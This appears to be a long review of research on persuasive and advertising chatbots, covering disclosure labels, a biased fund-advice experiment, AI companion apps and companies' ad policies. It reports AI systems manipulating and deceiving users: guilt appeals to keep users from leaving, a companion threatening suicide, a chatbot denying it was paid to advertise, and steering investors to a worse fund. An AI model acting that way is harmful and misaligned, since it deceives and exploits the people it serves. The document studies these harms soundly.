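In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the simplest kind of disclosure. Their chatbot asked 790 crowd workers for donations to Save the Children, and the workers could give any part of their $2 pay. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" next to each of its messages, and the others saw "Jessie (bot)".

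The researchers also varied the chatbot's opening. It asked two personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?", two general ones, such as whether the person had heard of the charity, all four, or none. This made eight randomly assigned groups of roughly 100 people each. Every group then got the same kinds of appeal in the same order. If people agreed to donate, the chatbot asked whether they would consider giving more.

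Overall, 45% donated, and the opening questions made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that donations depended on what people believed Jessie was, rather than on the name they saw.

The label did little to change that belief. One group saw the name "Jessie (bot)" at least ten times each, and 36.1% of them said afterwards that they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". The experiment can't show whether people overlooked the word "bot" or read it and didn't believe it, but some participants explained that the replies seemed "appropriate and heartfelt".

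People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate. Their odds of donating were an estimated 1.55 times those of people who thought it was a bot (e^0.44, from a logistic regression estimate of 0.44). Personal questions also worked better on people who thought Jessie was human.

One analysis included only participants who believed the identity they were shown, about half the sample going by the percentages above. Among them, "Jessie (bot)" multiplied the odds of a donation by e^−0.52, or about 0.59. If 50% of people would give to a Jessie they took for a human, about 37% would give to one they knew was a bot. The drop was significant when the chatbot opened with only personal questions, and people seem to dislike such questions from a machine.

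This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could randomly assign the name people saw but not whether they believed Jessie was human. People who saw plain "Jessie" and had an awkward conversation were more likely to suspect a bot, and the researchers excluded those who did. The people who remained had probably had smoother conversations. Awkward conversations stayed in the "Jessie (bot)" group, so part of the difference between the groups may come from conversation quality.

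People who thought the bot Jessie was human were more likely to promise one amount in the chat and then privately enter another. The researchers suggest that people feel they have to look generous in front of another person. If so, telling users they are talking to a machine would relieve some of the pressure to say yes.

That relief may shrink as agents improve. Even among people who knew Jessie was a bot, those who found it more competent were more likely to donate. Jessie was far less capable than today's language models. It followed a fixed agenda and misclassified about 16% of users' messages in testing.

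The people least likely to donate were those who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected it was a bot. An operator whose users will probably guess that they are talking to a bot therefore has a selfish reason to tell them.

### Ads in an ordinary chatbot

The people who talked to Jessie knew that the conversation was about a charity. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Michigan experiment, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, in which users had no reason to expect a sales pitch. The researchers told participants they were assessing a chatbot's personality, and participants used it for about half an hour for everyday tasks such as planning meals, writing stories and drafting cover letters.

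The 179 participants each used an ordinary chatbot, one that worked ads into its replies, or one with labelled ads. Each version ran on GPT-3.5 for some people and on the stronger GPT-4o for others, so the six groups had only about 30 people each.

The advertising system guessed each user's interests and personality from the chat. It picked a product at random from ten that matched the topic, and the model had instructions to work the product subtly into its reply. In the labelled version, a blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a window that listed the advertised products and the reasons the user was seeing them.

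According to the researchers' slides on the published paper, 51.7% of the people with labelled ads noticed the label, and two clicked on it. The 2024 version gives three clicks in one place and four in another. One person who opened the window found it "creepy" that the chatbot had built a profile of their character from a few requests.

People often noticed the products without realising they were advertised. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands in the replies. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the chatbot seem better informed.

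With GPT-4o, the labelled version of the chatbot scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality the researchers asked about. But people still rated the labelled version as more helpful and credible than the version without ads, so the label only partly cancelled the advantage from the ads.

Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many users preferred the replies with ads. But each participant used only one chatbot, so no participant compared the chatbots directly. The preference must be inferred from differences in ratings between small groups, some of which could be due to chance.

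Opinions became much harsher once the questionnaire asked about advertising. Participants called the ads intrusive and manipulative, and some said they felt tricked. The direct question had made them aware of the advertising in a way that the link under each reply had not. Similarly, in the bookshop experiment, some shoppers who had seen the labels gave up their books only after the researchers explained the promotion.

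The Michigan study can't show whether the label protected people from buying things they otherwise wouldn't have, because it didn't measure purchases and only seven people clicked on any link in the replies. The researchers also placed an ad wherever one was even slightly relevant, an average of nearly eight times per conversation. A company's ads might be harder to spot if they appeared less often.

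### Connecting the label with the argument

A user who has read and understood a label still has to remember it during the conversation. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's spare mental capacity affects whether they infer a persuader's motives. A user who is concentrating on writing a cover letter may have little capacity left to think about the agent's motives.

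One Michigan participant who was writing a job application letter received a draft with an ad in it, a sentence saying that the applicant used Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. If the participant had missed the ad, an employer would have read it as part of the application.

An advertisement can't always be separated from the rest of an answer. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks for help with a personal website, and the sponsored product is LinkedIn. The chatbot writes the code and includes a placeholder link to the user's LinkedIn profile. Many people would want that link on their site anyway, so it is both an advertisement and a reasonable part of the answer.

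Ai and colleagues could mark the exact words of their ads because they added each one to a finished answer. A typical ad had 25 words, and a typical answer had 194. When a model writes a whole recommendation to favour a sponsor, there is no separate ad to mark. In the bookshop, much of the sales pitch was in the lukewarm descriptions of the other books, and those descriptions were not labelled.

Labelling some items may make the unlabelled ones more persuasive. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of labels on pictures of faces, cites research in which people often treated content without a warning as verified and rated it more accurate. If sales talk works the same way, a shopper who sees "Sponsored" on one book could trust the chatbot's criticism of the other four more.

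Many people would rather ask the chatbot than click on a link. About 18 of the Michigan participants asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, as in "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at putting such requests ahead of the ads. One person asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

A truthful answer at that point would have helped more than the label, because the user had noticed the pitch and wanted to know about it. Tang and colleagues recommend letting users control ads and ask about them inside the chat, and highlighting text that a sponsor has influenced. But an answer helps only users who are suspicious enough to ask, so it can't replace a label that everyone sees.

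Operators have a commercial reason to make ads less noticeable. In Ai and colleagues' experiment, people generally liked answers less when the ad's position made it easier to notice. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users could therefore make the ads harder to notice without deciding to.

### Detecting sales talk automatically

If users often miss sales talk, software might detect it for them. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, had a language model write 630 conversations between a chatbot and a user, divided equally into three types. In the first, the user asks for a recommendation; in the second, the chatbot recommends a product unasked; and in the third, it recommends nothing. The imaginary users ranged from three-year-olds to elderly people. For just over half of the conversations, the instructions to the model also named one of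 eleven influence tactics, such as ingratiation or pressure.

Two people checked that each conversation matched its type. The researchers then tested how well different programs could sort the conversations by type. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only definitions of the three types | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering | 76.9% |
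| A small model trained on some of the conversations | 78.6% |
| GPT-4, given one example of each type | 86.4% |

The small model takes up about 400 megabytes, so it could run on the user's own phone or computer without sending private conversations elsewhere. It beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 was given only definitions, but GPT-4 did better when it was also given three examples.

Subtle pitches were the hardest to classify, even for people. The checkers found ten borderline cases, all unrequested recommendations with subtle wording. Software seems to have the same difficulty with social media posts. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a study in which language models did markedly worse on ambiguous posts and misread the most cues in hidden advertising. Detectors may therefore be least reliable on subtle pitches, which users most need help spotting.

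A detector with a perfect score on this test would still miss a lot of steering, because the test sorts conversations by who brought up the product. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study all asked for a book, so the hard sell they got would count as a requested recommendation. The test also doesn't account for who is paying, so a paid bookseller and an unpaid one who say the same thing would get the same label.

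False alarms would be another problem in real use, where unrequested pitches are probably rarer than in this dataset. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 conversations contain one, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 40 conversations with a pitch and 95 without one. A user who got that many false warnings would soon stop reading them.

Deol and colleagues intend their work for consumer protection agencies, where an investigator can check flagged conversations by hand. The researchers acknowledge that a company could use such data to train a chatbot that avoids detection, though they think their dataset is too small for that.

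Users without a detector have to rely on rules of thumb. Tang and Shin suggest looking for words such as "sponsored", watching for sudden changes of tone, and being more suspicious of little-known brands, since a model is likely to mention famous ones anyway. The advice about brands might expose an ad for an obscure supplement, but it would be less useful against ads for LinkedIn or Nike, two names that Tang and Shin's participants came across.

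### Reasons to disclose anyway

People can have a right to know who is paying for the advice they get, even if knowing wouldn't change what they buy. Some would refuse shopping advice from a paid program, but they can do so only if they are told it is paid. The average effect of disclosure across all shoppers can hide a large effect on these few.

A label can also leave a record that outsiders can check. Salvi and colleagues knew which books were sponsored, so they could show that the chatbot hedged more about the others. If operators had to mark sponsored products, an inspector could make the same comparison in a real shop. Without the marks, the inspector has to guess from the wording, as Deol and colleagues' detectors do.

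Such records depend on operators to mark ads properly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes a review of about 50 videos by 15 TikTok influencers popular with minors. Some influencers disclosed advertising only through hashtags or promotional codes, without switching on TikTok's disclosure setting. Viewers could still read the hashtag, but the videos were missing from TikTok's Commercial Content Library, where an auditor might search for them.

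Many influencers disclose nothing. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* cites a 2018 estimate that only about 10% of affiliate content (content that earns its makers a commission) on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. Chatbot operators have less excuse, because the software that inserts an ad can record it when it does so.

These are good reasons to require disclosure, but disclosure alone isn't enough. In the bookshop, the labelled chatbot sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its sales pitch. A rule that required labels but didn't restrict the pitch would therefore allow the method that steered more people. The operator could also dismiss complaints about one-sided advice by saying that users had seen the label.

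### The user who knows everything

Recognising a pitch doesn't make people immune to it. Even if all four steps succeed, a shopper can read the label, know that the chatbot is paid to sell one of five books, recognise that its description of the book is flattering, and still buy it. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a significant effect even on participants who noticed that it was trying to influence them.

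Sometimes a chatbot does nothing wrong by recommending a sponsored book. If the shopper wants a novel about a lighthouse and the sponsored book is the only one, the chatbot has given a good reason to buy it, whether or not the chatbot earns a commission.

In other cases, the shopper knows that the advice is biased but has nothing to put in its place. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the sponsored book would suit them. After the chatbot praises it, the odds should become

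new odds = old odds × (chance of praise if the book suits them ÷ chance of praise if it doesn't)

An impartial adviser might praise 80% of suitable books and 20% of unsuitable ones. If the odds that a book suits the shopper start at 1 to 1, that adviser's praise would raise them to 4 to 1. A chatbot praises the sponsored book whether or not it suits the shopper, so its praise is no evidence that the book is suitable, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

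The shopper should be equally sceptical of the chatbot's remarks about the other four books. A shopper who does this perfectly still has five unfamiliar titles and no good way to choose between them. They may well pick the sponsored one because they have heard the most about it. The label gives them a reason to discount the chatbot's advice, but they still don't know what a fair adviser would have said.

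Salvi and colleagues came close to testing fully informed shoppers when they revealed which books were sponsored. Most shoppers who had kept their book still kept it, but their only alternative was a dollar. The researchers didn't offer them another, fairly described book, so nobody knows how many would have switched to one.

Recognising a tactic may not remove the feeling it produces either. A donor can recognise a guilt appeal, think it unfair and still feel guilty enough to give. Another label wouldn't help this donor, or the shopper with five unfamiliar books. The operator would have to change what the agent does, for example by having it describe every book equally fully or accept a refusal without appealing to guilt.

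## How buyers are harmed

Whether an operator ought to change what its agent does depends partly on what users lose. Steering someone doesn't always cost them anything. A person whom Werner and colleagues' assistant talked into *Norwegian Wood* might have enjoyed it as much as *Kafka on the Shore*. Harm is the result of a comparison:

harm = how well off the buyer would have been without the agent's influence − how well off the buyer is now

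For a steered buyer, this can be zero. It can also be negative, if the agent has talked them into something better.

Buyers can lose more than money, and each kind of loss needs its own measurement.

| Harm | What the buyer loses | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A worse or dearer purchase | Money or quality | Compare prices and quality with those of similar buyers who had no agent |
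| Loss of control | The power to decide, refuse or leave | Count what people do after saying no or goodbye, and ask later whether they stand by it |
| Exposure of personal details | Privacy | Count what people reveal to the agent but not to an ordinary shop, and trace who receives it |
| Damaged trust | The ability to rely on advice | Test whether people who got bad advice later ignore good advice |

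A buyer can suffer one of these harms without the others. For example, a customer who gives in to nagging has lost some control over the decision, even if the camera they buy is excellent and they lose no money. Someone who follows an honest but mistaken recommendation loses money, though they chose freely.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

It is hard to prove that somebody bought the wrong camera, because some people want a long zoom and others a camera that fits in a pocket. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by offering people two imaginary index funds, one of which always paid less than the other (economists call this a dominated option).

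Their experiment simulated a savings plan. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. Investors first chose how many of the 100 units to invest every period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. They saw the fees of the two funds, which tracked the same index, only after making this choice. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

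An investor who puts in x units each period gets back

payout = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × G

where G depends only on how the index moves. G is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which one pays more. For someone who invests all 100 units, the payouts are

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 × G = 89.18 × G

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 × G = 91.18 × G

This investor gets 2.2% less from fund A than from fund B whether the index rises or falls, so appetite for risk can't justify choosing A. The purchase fee takes a larger share of small investments, so fund A is better for anyone who invests 66 units or fewer. Someone who invests 45 units loses 3.3% by choosing B.

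G averages about 11.1, so an investor with 100 units per period would lose only about 22 units, or 6 pence, by choosing the wrong fund. The loss would be 8 pence if the index rose every time and 2 pence if it fell every time. But real savers pay fees for decades. If a fund charges half a percentage point a year more than an identical one, a lump sum left in it for 30 years ends up about 14% smaller.

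### What the advice did

Of the 300 investors who had no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The study's other investors consulted an adviser, either a chatbot or a human, and a random draw decided which fund that adviser would promote. The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, and its instructions named the fund but suggested no sales tactics. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

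| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person with no special expertise | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person who works as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Out of 1,000 people choosing alone, about 363 would pick the worse fund. If the neutral chatbot promoted that fund, 656 would pick it. So about 293 people who would otherwise have picked the better fund would lose money because of the bad advice.

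The model could work out the fees. When the researchers asked it to identify the better fund in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from the instruction to promote the worse fund. The model also needed very little conversation to steer investors, who could send up to ten messages but most commonly sent one.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this did not significantly change how much the chatbot influenced them. But they weren't told which fund earned the bonus, so an investor who suspected the advice couldn't tell whether to follow it or do the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that a vague disclosure is weak, but it doesn't test one that names the promoted fund.

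The chatbot clearly moved people more than the lay advisers did, by 9.9 percentage points towards the better fund and 13.6 points towards the worse one. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain. Only 200 investors talked to one, and when the adviser promoted the worse fund, the difference from the chatbot was small enough to be due to chance.

The chatbot also steered investors who would have chosen well on their own to the worse fund. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without help, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other. Many may never have worked out which fund was better. Fund B was better for them and also had the lower percentage fee, so they could have picked it out of a habit of choosing the lowest percentage. A confident adviser can easily argue against such a habit.

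People who got bad advice were nearly as satisfied with it as people who got good advice. On a five-point scale, participants rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. An operator that monitored only customer satisfaction could easily miss the harm. Hiraoka and colleagues included satisfaction in their camera agent's reward to protect the customer, but this would have done very little to protect investors in this experiment.

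### Paying more for a T-shirt

The evidence of harm is less clear in ordinary shopping, where no product is worse for everyone. Zac and Gal gave 265 people a budget of €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to steer people towards more expensive products.

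People spent more with a chatbot than with search. The increase was largest with the version instructed to sell, at over €1 on average, or about 7% of the whole budget, but people also spent more with the plain versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no such instruction. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings.

The instructed chatbot used sales lines that are common in clothes shops. It suggested that someone looking for a black T-shirt spend a little more on one that would last, adding, "Trust me, it might save you in the long run!" A more expensive T-shirt sometimes does save money, but the chatbot had instructions to say such things whether or not they were true of the shirt it was recommending.

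These shoppers were harmed in the sense that they paid more, but they may have got something for the extra money. Star ratings are a rough measure of quality. Buyers often judge an item against its price, so a cheap shirt and a sturdier, more expensive one can both get four and a half stars. A shopper may also like a well-known brand enough to pay more for it. To find out whether the purchases were worth the extra money, researchers would have to track how the clothes held up for a year, or ask buyers after a few weeks whether they would pay the same again.

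Larger spending figures are even weaker evidence of harm. The Miami Herald's *AI-referred US shoppers browse longer, spend more per visit, data shows* cites the analytics firm Adobe's finding that in May 2026, shoppers who reached a retailer's site from a chatbot brought in 53% more revenue per visit than other shoppers. They may have spent more because the chatbot had already helped them find what they wanted.

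Chatbots can also cost people money by being wrong. According to Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* (2026), the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy. They sometimes recommended computers that didn't exist and gave incorrect technical details. A wrong specification is harder to catch than a nonexistent laptop, and a shopper might notice it only after paying.

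### Not letting people leave

A loss of control is easiest to see when people have already said what they want. In the bookshop experiment, most buyers who had kept their sponsored books still kept them after learning about the sponsorship, which suggests that they stood by their choice. Companion apps provide a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, and they earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras such as pictures. They allow a more direct test because users who say goodbye have decided to leave, and researchers can see how the app responds.

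*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the companion replied with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others appealed to curiosity, for example by offering a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken. The language model GPT-4o played the users, so the 37% figure doesn't show how often real people get such replies.

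Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the apps this opening. In records of real conversations with three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and among some of the longest, more than half did. The most attached users therefore give the apps the most chances to use these tactics.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement afterwards, such as the number of messages people sent, by as much as 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence of lost control, since they had already decided to leave. A few extra messages are a small loss for most people, but the loss is larger if this happens every night or if the app charges by the message.

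### Companions that sell more of themselves

On some apps, arguing with an AI companion can cost the user money. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion would get angry during arguments and block her, and she would have to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and after that she had to pay.

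When another woman tried to break up with her AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try such a relationship again. Another user had created the character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from any plan to keep a customer.

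Chen and Hiniker conclude that these apps are designed to keep their users. Their interviews show that a quarrel can lead to a payment, but not that a company planned it. A model that imitates romantic fiction will produce jealous scenes without being asked to. The company still profits from the extra messages, and it can see in its records how often a quarrel leads to a sale.

The apps' screens are better evidence of what the companies intended, because people designed them. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded themselves signing up for, using and cancelling five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They looked for "dark patterns", designs that serve the company against the user's interests. They counted 87 cases of missing, unclear or misleading information and 100 of lopsided or restricted choices, such as a large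 "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. Two researchers checked most of the material for each app and sometimes disagreed about whether a design was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

Several of the designs use the user's relationship with the companion to sell. Paradot told the user it was forming memories of them, then pitched an upgrade when they tried to view those memories. Replika showed the companion in the background of its subscription screens and had it express pleasure when the user bought it something. Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it would see the prices again. When the researchers said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion replied that it valued their friendship and would miss them deeply.

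All five apps also sold their own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to track how much real money they have spent. Paradot promised paying users a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion. Rauh and colleagues didn't test the paid models systematically, but the pictures they got across the apps were worse than the ones in the apps' own displays. One reviewer of Nomi in Google's app store wrote that the paid features still didn't work "after it took my money". This is only one customer's account, but the researchers found similar complaints about other apps.

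### Children and lonely users

These sales pitches have more force on lonely people. Someone with no friends may not want to lose a program that claims to miss them, because nobody else seems to care. Children may also take such claims more literally than adults do. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and as many as a third had discussed a serious matter with one instead of with a person.

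The most serious charges are mostly allegations. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. One of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, says in *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025) that Luka's advertising promised vulnerable people therapeutic benefits that no clinical trial had confirmed. Another, Encode, accuses the company of exploiting users "for their time, money, and personal data". The FTC did not endorse these claims by receiving the complaint.

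In June 2025, a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, alleging deceptive practices and the unlicensed practice of medicine. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a statement from the Illinois Attorney General, also describes some Character.AI characters as presenting themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Users who believe these characters are relying on a false claim about the product.

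The same statement describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion companies have settled five wrongful-death cases. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the company caused the death. If the claims are true, the harm is far worse than any bad purchase, and none of the four measurements would capture it.

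Two American cases against ordinary apps involve a related trick, giving users the false impression that somebody is interested in them. Match, a dating company, sent notices about supposed admirers to get people to subscribe. Chen and Hiniker report that this led to a permanent order restricting its deceptive advertising. After a referral from the FTC, the US government filed a complaint that alleges the makers of Sendit, a messaging app for children and young teenagers, deceived users about messages they had received. A companion chatbot that claims to have been thinking about the user all day appeals to much the same hope, though neither case shows a chatbot deceiving users this way.

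### What people tell a chatbot

People tell companion chatbots things they would never tell a shop. Character.AI holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, including those of children. When the company went bankrupt, it became possible that a buyer would acquire those conversations. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect the conversations in any sale. The states' own investigation had found potential violations of privacy and consumer law, but that finding is not a ruling that the company broke the law.

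The harm from revealing personal information to a sales agent is hard to judge at the time of the conversation. If the company goes bankrupt a few years later, the record may pass to another company with different owners and perhaps different promises about how it will be used. Researchers could at least measure how much an agent gets people to reveal by randomly assigning some of them an agent that asks only for what the task requires.

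Some apps encourage people to reveal more about themselves. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's companion keeps a "diary" whose entries seemed to prompt users to talk about themselves. Linky suggested that users turn off their VPN, which hides their location. Some default settings made profiles public. According to Mills, Italy has fined Replika €5 million under European data protection law.

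An operator could use the details people reveal in these conversations to find the sales pitch that works best on each person, though the charity research found only weak links between personality and tactics. Exposing these details is harmful even if it leads to no sale, for example when a person's employer or former partner reads the conversations.

### The cost of not trusting advice

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people talking also damaged their trust. People felt manipulated, and were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies did the most damage. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to let them end a conversation when they want to.

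Buyers are right to stop trusting a bad adviser, but they are harmed if they stop trusting good ones too. In the fund experiment, 87.2% of investors chose the better fund when the neutral chatbot promoted it, compared with 63.7% of those who had no advice. These results suggest that if one bad experience led everyone to ignore such honest advice, about 235 in every 1,000 would make a mistake that the advice would have prevented. Nobody has yet tested whether people react this strongly. In Zac and Gal's experiment, people who used a chatbot reported less trust than those who used search but still spent more, so reported trust may be a poor guide to behavior.

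### When the advice is good

The same persuasive skill can help people. In the fund experiment, investors who put in 66 units or fewer gained the most from the helpful chatbot. Only 28.1% of them found the better fund on their own, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 85.6% when the bank's chatbot did. The bank also earned its bonus in these cases, so most of its customers ended up better off even though its motive was selfish.

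Good advice could matter more over a lifetime of financial decisions than in a six-period game. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane and colleagues had a representative sample of people write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen if they followed GPT-5.2's answers. The advice would move them towards broad share funds and larger savings, much as economic theory recommends. Real people follow advice less faithfully than the simulation assumes. Felix Schakols, a marketing researcher, told Swissinfo that chatbots also save people time on more everyday purchases, for example in comparing the clauses and deductibles of insurance policies.

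Companions also help some users. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness. One of the young men Chen and Hiniker interviewed is autistic and feels that his family doesn't understand this. His companion falsely claims to have had the same trouble with its own family, but he says that talking to it helps his mental health and is worth the $40 he pays. The invented family may be objectionable, but he still seems to benefit from the product.

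For the funds, it is possible to calculate how often a chatbot would have to promote the better option to be worth consulting. If q is the share of cases in which it does, the share of people who choose well is

34.4% + q × (87.2% − 34.4%)

This exceeds the 63.7% who choose well alone only when q is above about 0.55. If the operator picked funds by tossing a coin, slightly fewer customers would choose well than if they chose alone. If it picked funds by commission, it would help customers only if the better funds tended to pay higher commissions. Greubel and colleagues cite research on Indian life insurance in which agents on commission recommended strictly dominated policies.

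## Sales chatbots in use and the rules that bind them

Customers rarely know how often a chatbot recommends the better product, but they can find out who pays the company behind it and what that company has promised about the chatbot's answers. By December 2026, ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot all carried advertising, and most of the consumer law that applies to them was written before they existed.

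### Which assistants carry advertising

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to American adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, and people on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

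Google is also showing more ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in October Google extended the ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, began showing them on follow-up questions. Someone who asks about laptops and then asks for models under $1,000 may now see ads both times.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official documents in May 2026.

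| Assistant | Advertising or selling | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below the answer | Ads don't influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation | Ads stay separate, with a line explaining their connection to the chat |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the AI summary | Google's usual ad auctions choose them |
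| Meta AI | Help with finding products | Meta may use the chats to target ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases in the chat | Advertisers can't pay to appear in the listings |
| Claude | None | No ads, and no product placements that users didn't ask for |

Anthropic, Claude's developer, used a Super Bowl commercial to announce that it would keep Claude free of ads. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) describes the commercial, in which a "therapist" gives some bland advice and then pitches a paid dating app for meeting older women. Anthropic earns its money mainly from businesses and subscriptions, so it can more easily do without ads. It was still ruling them out in late November, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that its stock market listing and heavy financial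 commitments could test the policy.

A company can also take a share of sales without showing ads. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way of buying inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each purchase and that the fee wouldn't affect which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, which gave OpenAI's commercial partners an advantage.

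### What the companies promise about their answers

OpenAI's published rule is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also says that ads are always labelled as sponsored and visually separate from the answer. Anthropic goes further in *Claude is a space to think*, promising that users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations, "nor will Claude's responses be influenced by advertisers".

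These promises concern outside advertisers, so a company could keep them and still train its assistant to recommend the company's own paid services, which Qiu and Mei call self-preferencing. Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers: mentioning a product, framing the information around it, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over the long term. The labels and separate boxes address the first tier. The one-sided descriptions in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop belong to the second, where there may be no separate advertisement to label.

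Company rules can also change quickly, so users who want to know what protects them have to keep checking. In February, OpenAI said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisers, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), and had changed its rules four times since March. The August decision needn't contradict the February promise, which covered where ads appear rather than who may advertise.

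After these changes, OpenAI still promises that payment doesn't influence answers. But it also wrote in August that it would explore letting businesses interact with people "in more native ways in ChatGPT". Native advertising usually means ads that look like the content around them, and OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it would keep such formats separate from the answer.

### How shops instruct their own assistants

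Retailers publish much less about their assistants than OpenAI does about its ads. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write text to go with them based on the conversation. The same assistant would then both advise the shopper and introduce the ad.

Tannenbaum describes Javo in more detail than is usual for automated sales agents. But Javo also learned from records of past customers, so reading its written instructions would not reveal everything that shapes its replies.

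A shop may also favour a product because it is more profitable, with no advertiser involved. Most shoppers expect this from a shop to some extent, but they may expect it less from an assistant that asks about their needs and then calls one camera the best match.

### Why companies want to sell in conversations

Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies once called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". But models are expensive to run, and most people don't pay for them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the ads as a way to help cover OpenAI's AI costs.

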